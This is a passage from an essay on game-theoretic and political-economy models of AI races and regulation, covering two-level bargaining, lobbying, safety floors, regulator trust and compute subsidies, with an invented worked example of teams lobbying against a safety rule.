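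Putnam called this a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from different countries reach a tentative deal. At Level II, the groups that matter in each country accept or reject it, by a vote or informally. A country's win-set is all the deals these groups would accept. The negotiators can succeed only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose two countries are bargaining over a number from 0 to 10. Country A wants it high and can accept anything from 4 up. Country B wants it low and can accept anything up to 7, so any deal between 4 and 7 is possible. If B's legislature requires a two-thirds majority and would reject anything above 5, the deal has to be between 4 and 5, which is better for B. A negotiator can therefore gain from having demanding opponents at home. But if B's legislature requires unanimity and would reject anything above 3, no deal is possible.

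Race models also leave out a risk from domestic politics. In those models, a state breaks a promise because it gains by cheating. Putnam adds involuntary defection, in which a leader intends to keep a promise but can't get it accepted at home. For example, an American president might promise China more chips in return for limits on AI, but Congress, which was considering tighter export controls in late 2026, could make that promise impossible to keep. Inspections would not prevent this, because the breach would not be hidden.

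Disagreement within a country can also make a deal easier to reach. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of a country's voters would accept only deal A, 45 percent would accept only deal B, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal then has 55 percent support when the alternative is no deal. If 90 percent would accept only A, B would have at most 10 percent support. A country divided over AI might therefore have more deals open to it than one united behind a single policy.

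In Culpepper's account, publicity helps the public against business, but it can also make international agreements harder to reach. Putnam argues that it often brings in groups that have little to lose if negotiations fail, which shrinks the win-set. An AI treaty negotiated in public might contain fewer favours for companies but be less likely to be agreed.

Grossman and Helpman combined domestic politics and international bargaining in a formal model of large countries. Each government sets tariffs to please its own lobbies and ignores the political trouble this causes abroad. Even if neither government is benevolent, both can gain from a deal that opens each market to the other's most powerful exporters. Grossman and Helpman also found that free trade agreements are most likely to pass when they may do harm, because an agreement that mainly takes business from outsiders upsets few organised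 groups at home. By the same logic, an AI agreement might pass most easily if the harm fell on countries that had not taken part in the talks.

### AI models with a government in them

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the industry as a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical screening. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both. The developer then does some safety work, the specialist adds more, and they share revenue that grows with the safety of the final product. With equal costs and an even revenue split, the formulas for the simplest version give these results.

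| Rule | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Floor of 0.4 for the specialist only | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak floor makes the product less safe. The developer leaves all the safety work to the specialist, who has to reach 0.4 anyway. With strong floors for both, each company does more because it knows the other must meet its floor too.

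The companies can't lobby this regulator, but their profits indicate which rules they would ask for. The developer would prefer the weak floor for specialists to no rule, while the specialist would oppose it. This fits OpenAI's request that the EU not classify general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Both companies would like the strong floors best, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this could explain why some firms publicly call for regulation. That result depends on customers paying more for safety, which is less likely if an accident would mainly hurt other people. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies a similar supply chain and finds that competition among the firms that use a model generally increases investment in safety, because the provider can charge them more for a safer model.

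*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) adds users and a regulator with interests of its own. Suppose the regulator receives 4 in funding whenever people adopt AI, and checking developers costs it 1. If users trust AI regardless, the regulator nets 3 by checking and 4 by not checking, so it doesn't check. Heavier fines for unsafe developers then make no difference, because nobody imposes them. If users instead avoid AI whenever the regulator has a bad record, it nets 3 by checking and nothing otherwise. Government rewards for catching unsafe developers can also help, as long as the AI is not too risky for users.

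This regulator is the closest to one that companies could capture, but developers don't pay it, and its only temptation is to save money. A captured regulator might be harder to detect, since it could carry out many inspections and never find anything. *Trust or Check?* (2026) extends this kind of model to repeated dealings and warns that companies can shift growing risks onto users who trust them too readily. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses language models to play users, developers and regulators. It acknowledges that real companies may move to escape strict rules and that regulators compete with each other.

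Han and colleagues had already found that punishing all unsafe developers can suppress useful risk-taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets developers choose whether to promise to be safe. The promise takes effect only if the rival makes it too. Sanctions then slow down a developer that breaks it, but if the rival imposes them itself, it also loses some speed. A developer that prefers to take risks can refuse to promise and go unpunished, but its rival will then usually take risks as well, so refusing doesn't give it an easy lead. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports much less unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone under this arrangement, without the loss of innovation that general sanctions cause outside that zone.

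In the model, sanctions come from the rival or from an outside body such as the EU, and companies can't lobby to change them. In practice, a company may offer a promise to avoid a law, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it proposed a voluntary partnership in exchange for relief from state rules. A model that compares promises with general sanctions leaves out the laws that such promises might prevent.

Governments can also influence a race through the price of computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Whether cheaper computing power helps depends largely on θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and a company doubles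 the amount it uses for each. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19 percent if θ is 0.5, but fall by about 29 percent if θ is 2.

The model's most striking policy implications concern subsidies. A big enough subsidy for one company can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer keep up and the company can be careful without losing its lead. A moderate subsidy can do harm, even if it goes to a company that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving the model for many sets of values, so the conclusions are not mathematically proven.

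The government in this model wants only safety, and nobody can lobby it. If a real government planned to give one company an enormous subsidy, every company would claim to be the careful one. If the government then gave each company a small subsidy to avoid a quarrel, it could make the race more dangerous than if it had done nothing.

Xiao's Columbia University dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), models how states invest in technologies while risking foreign restrictions. Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, rather than when it is greatest, and explains the American chip controls this way. That explanation is doubtful, because China still met only about 30 percent of its own chip demand in 2024, two years after the controls began.

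Xiao's evidence on how states judge each other is more original. After Google DeepMind released AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, in 2016, the Chinese military published significantly more about AI than Xiao's statistical comparison predicted it would have without the release. A company's product can apparently alarm a foreign government without any politician talking about a race. The dissertation's summary describes companies as signals of national strength and doesn't mention them lobbying their own governments.

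### A race with a lobby

A small addition to Armstrong's model shows what lobbying could change. This example is not from any of the papers above, and its compliance and lobbying figures are invented.

Five teams are racing for a prize worth 100. The risk of disaster is 0.6, so each team can expect 0.4 × 100/5 = 8. A proposed safety floor would cut the risk to 0.1 and raise each team's expected payoff to 18. In the original model, every team would welcome the rule. But if complying costs each team 25, for example in staff, paperwork and delayed products, each team gains 10 from the safer race and loses 15 overall.

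If the teams spend a total of L on lobbying and their opponents make an effort of 3, the chance of blocking the rule is L/(L + 3). Jensen and colleagues use the same type of formula for the race itself. Acting together, the teams have 75 to lose, and they stop spending when one more unit no longer pays for itself:

75 × 3/(L + 3)² = 1, so L = 12

A team acting alone considers only its own loss of 15, so total spending stops at about 3.7. The table also shows the results if the rule's supporters make four times the effort.

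| Supporters' effort | How the teams lobby | Total lobbying | Chance of blocking the rule | Expected risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Together | 12 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Separately | 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 12 | Together | 18 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 12 | Separately | 1.4 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Cooperation between the teams to block the rule makes the world more dangerous here, although race models usually treat cooperation as the remedy. The teams would do better still if they also agreed to be equally careful, since each would gain 10 without the compliance costs. But they can easily check whether everyone has paid for a lobbying campaign, while checking whether everyone is being careful is much harder. They may therefore cooperate to block the rule but fail to cooperate on being careful.

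Compliance costs determine which side the teams take. If the costs were below 10, the teams would lobby for the rule, as the race model predicts. If the teams had different amounts to lose and acted separately, only the one with the most to lose would spend anything. This is an extreme form of Olson's point that a group's biggest member pays for the others.

The example also assumes that nobody leaves the race, although a team that complies ends up with −7. If teams can quit, two will, and the other three get 5 each. All five are still worse off than without the rule, but their combined loss falls from 75 to 25. Even if they lobby together, they now spend only about 5.7, and the expected risk falls to 0.43.

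If a more expensive rule raised the compliance cost to 32, only two teams would stay, and each would get 13, compared with 8 when there is no rule. Two teams that expected to stay would therefore support this rule, even though they opposed the cheaper one. The race model now includes the strategy of raising rivals' costs that Salop and Scheffman described.

### Is so much simplification worth it?

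Simple models let researchers change one thing at a time. In the example, lowering the compliance cost from 25 to 9 makes every team change sides, and the lower cost must be the cause because nothing else changed. Real laws don't allow this comparison. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 differed in their penalties, their supporters, and the year legislators considered them, so it is hard to tell which difference won Anthropic's firm support for SB 53.

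Models can also be used to study events that have never happened. Stigler could compare truck weight limits because many American states had already set them, but there are no records of earlier races to build superintelligence. A researcher can reason from assumptions or draw on cases that may be too different, such as the race for missiles.

Finally, a formal model's assumptions are explicit, so other people can find the one that matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues discovered that public information makes a race more dangerous only when the race is very decisive. They could do so because Armstrong and colleagues had written down exactly how a team wins. A verbal argument about secrecy might have gone unchallenged for longer. Alalawi and colleagues complain that most debate about AI regulation is verbal and doesn't lead to formal predictions.

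However, an exact result can still be wrong. The risk of 0.6 in Armstrong's model depends on values for enmity and skill that nobody has measured. Leaving something out is also harmless only if it wouldn't change the answer, and adding a lobby to the race reversed the firms' attitude to the rule. Putnam criticised some work on foreign policy as a "unitary-actor model run amok", because officials in the same government usually disagree about the national interest. But Putnam did not object to formal models in general, and hoped that others would turn the two-level game from a metaphor into mathematics.

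Political economists face the opposite criticism, that they can explain any outcome after the fact. Putnam's example is that some scholars defined a "strong" state as one that can overcome domestic resistance, and then used its strength to explain why it had done so. Claims about the power of AI companies can be circular in the same way if the only evidence of a company's power is that it got what it wanted.

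The best reply is Goldberg and Maggi's test. Grossman and Helpman's formula implies that differences in protection between industries should depend only on whether an industry has a lobby, how its output compares with imports, and how buyers respond to prices. Among industries with lobbies, protection should fall as imports take a larger share of the market, while among the rest it should rise. Few people would have guessed this pattern without the model, and the data could have contradicted it.

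Goldberg and Maggi tested these predictions on American barriers to manufactured imports in 1983. They left out tariffs because governments set them in international negotiations. The data broadly fitted the predictions, although the evidence for industries with lobbies was weak. They then added other possible causes, such as unemployment and union membership, but none improved the fit significantly. They admit that this was not a strict test, because they had no well-specified rival theory for comparison.

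The results also implied a smaller role for money. Goldberg and Maggi estimated β at about 0.98, so the government valued a dollar of public welfare about 49 times as much as a dollar of contributions. *Protection for Sale* (Goldberg and Maggi 1997), an earlier version of the study, put the ratio between 50 and 88. With β at 0.98, the 50 percent tariff in the earlier example shrinks to about 1 percent. A policy that cost the public $1 million would have to bring in $49 million in contributions for the government to adopt it.

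A government like this would be very expensive to bribe, but it could still be misled. Economists can estimate what a steel tariff costs the public, whereas officials get much of what they know about an AI model's dangers from its developer. If the developer persuades them that a rule would prevent little harm, it doesn't need to outbid the public. By 2000, Grossman and Helpman had begun studying when politicians can believe advice from people with a stake in the decision.

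There are too few leading AI companies and AI laws to repeat Goldberg and Maggi's comparison across industries. But researchers could follow their example by estimating what each company would gain or lose from a bill before the company takes a position on it, and publishing the estimate.
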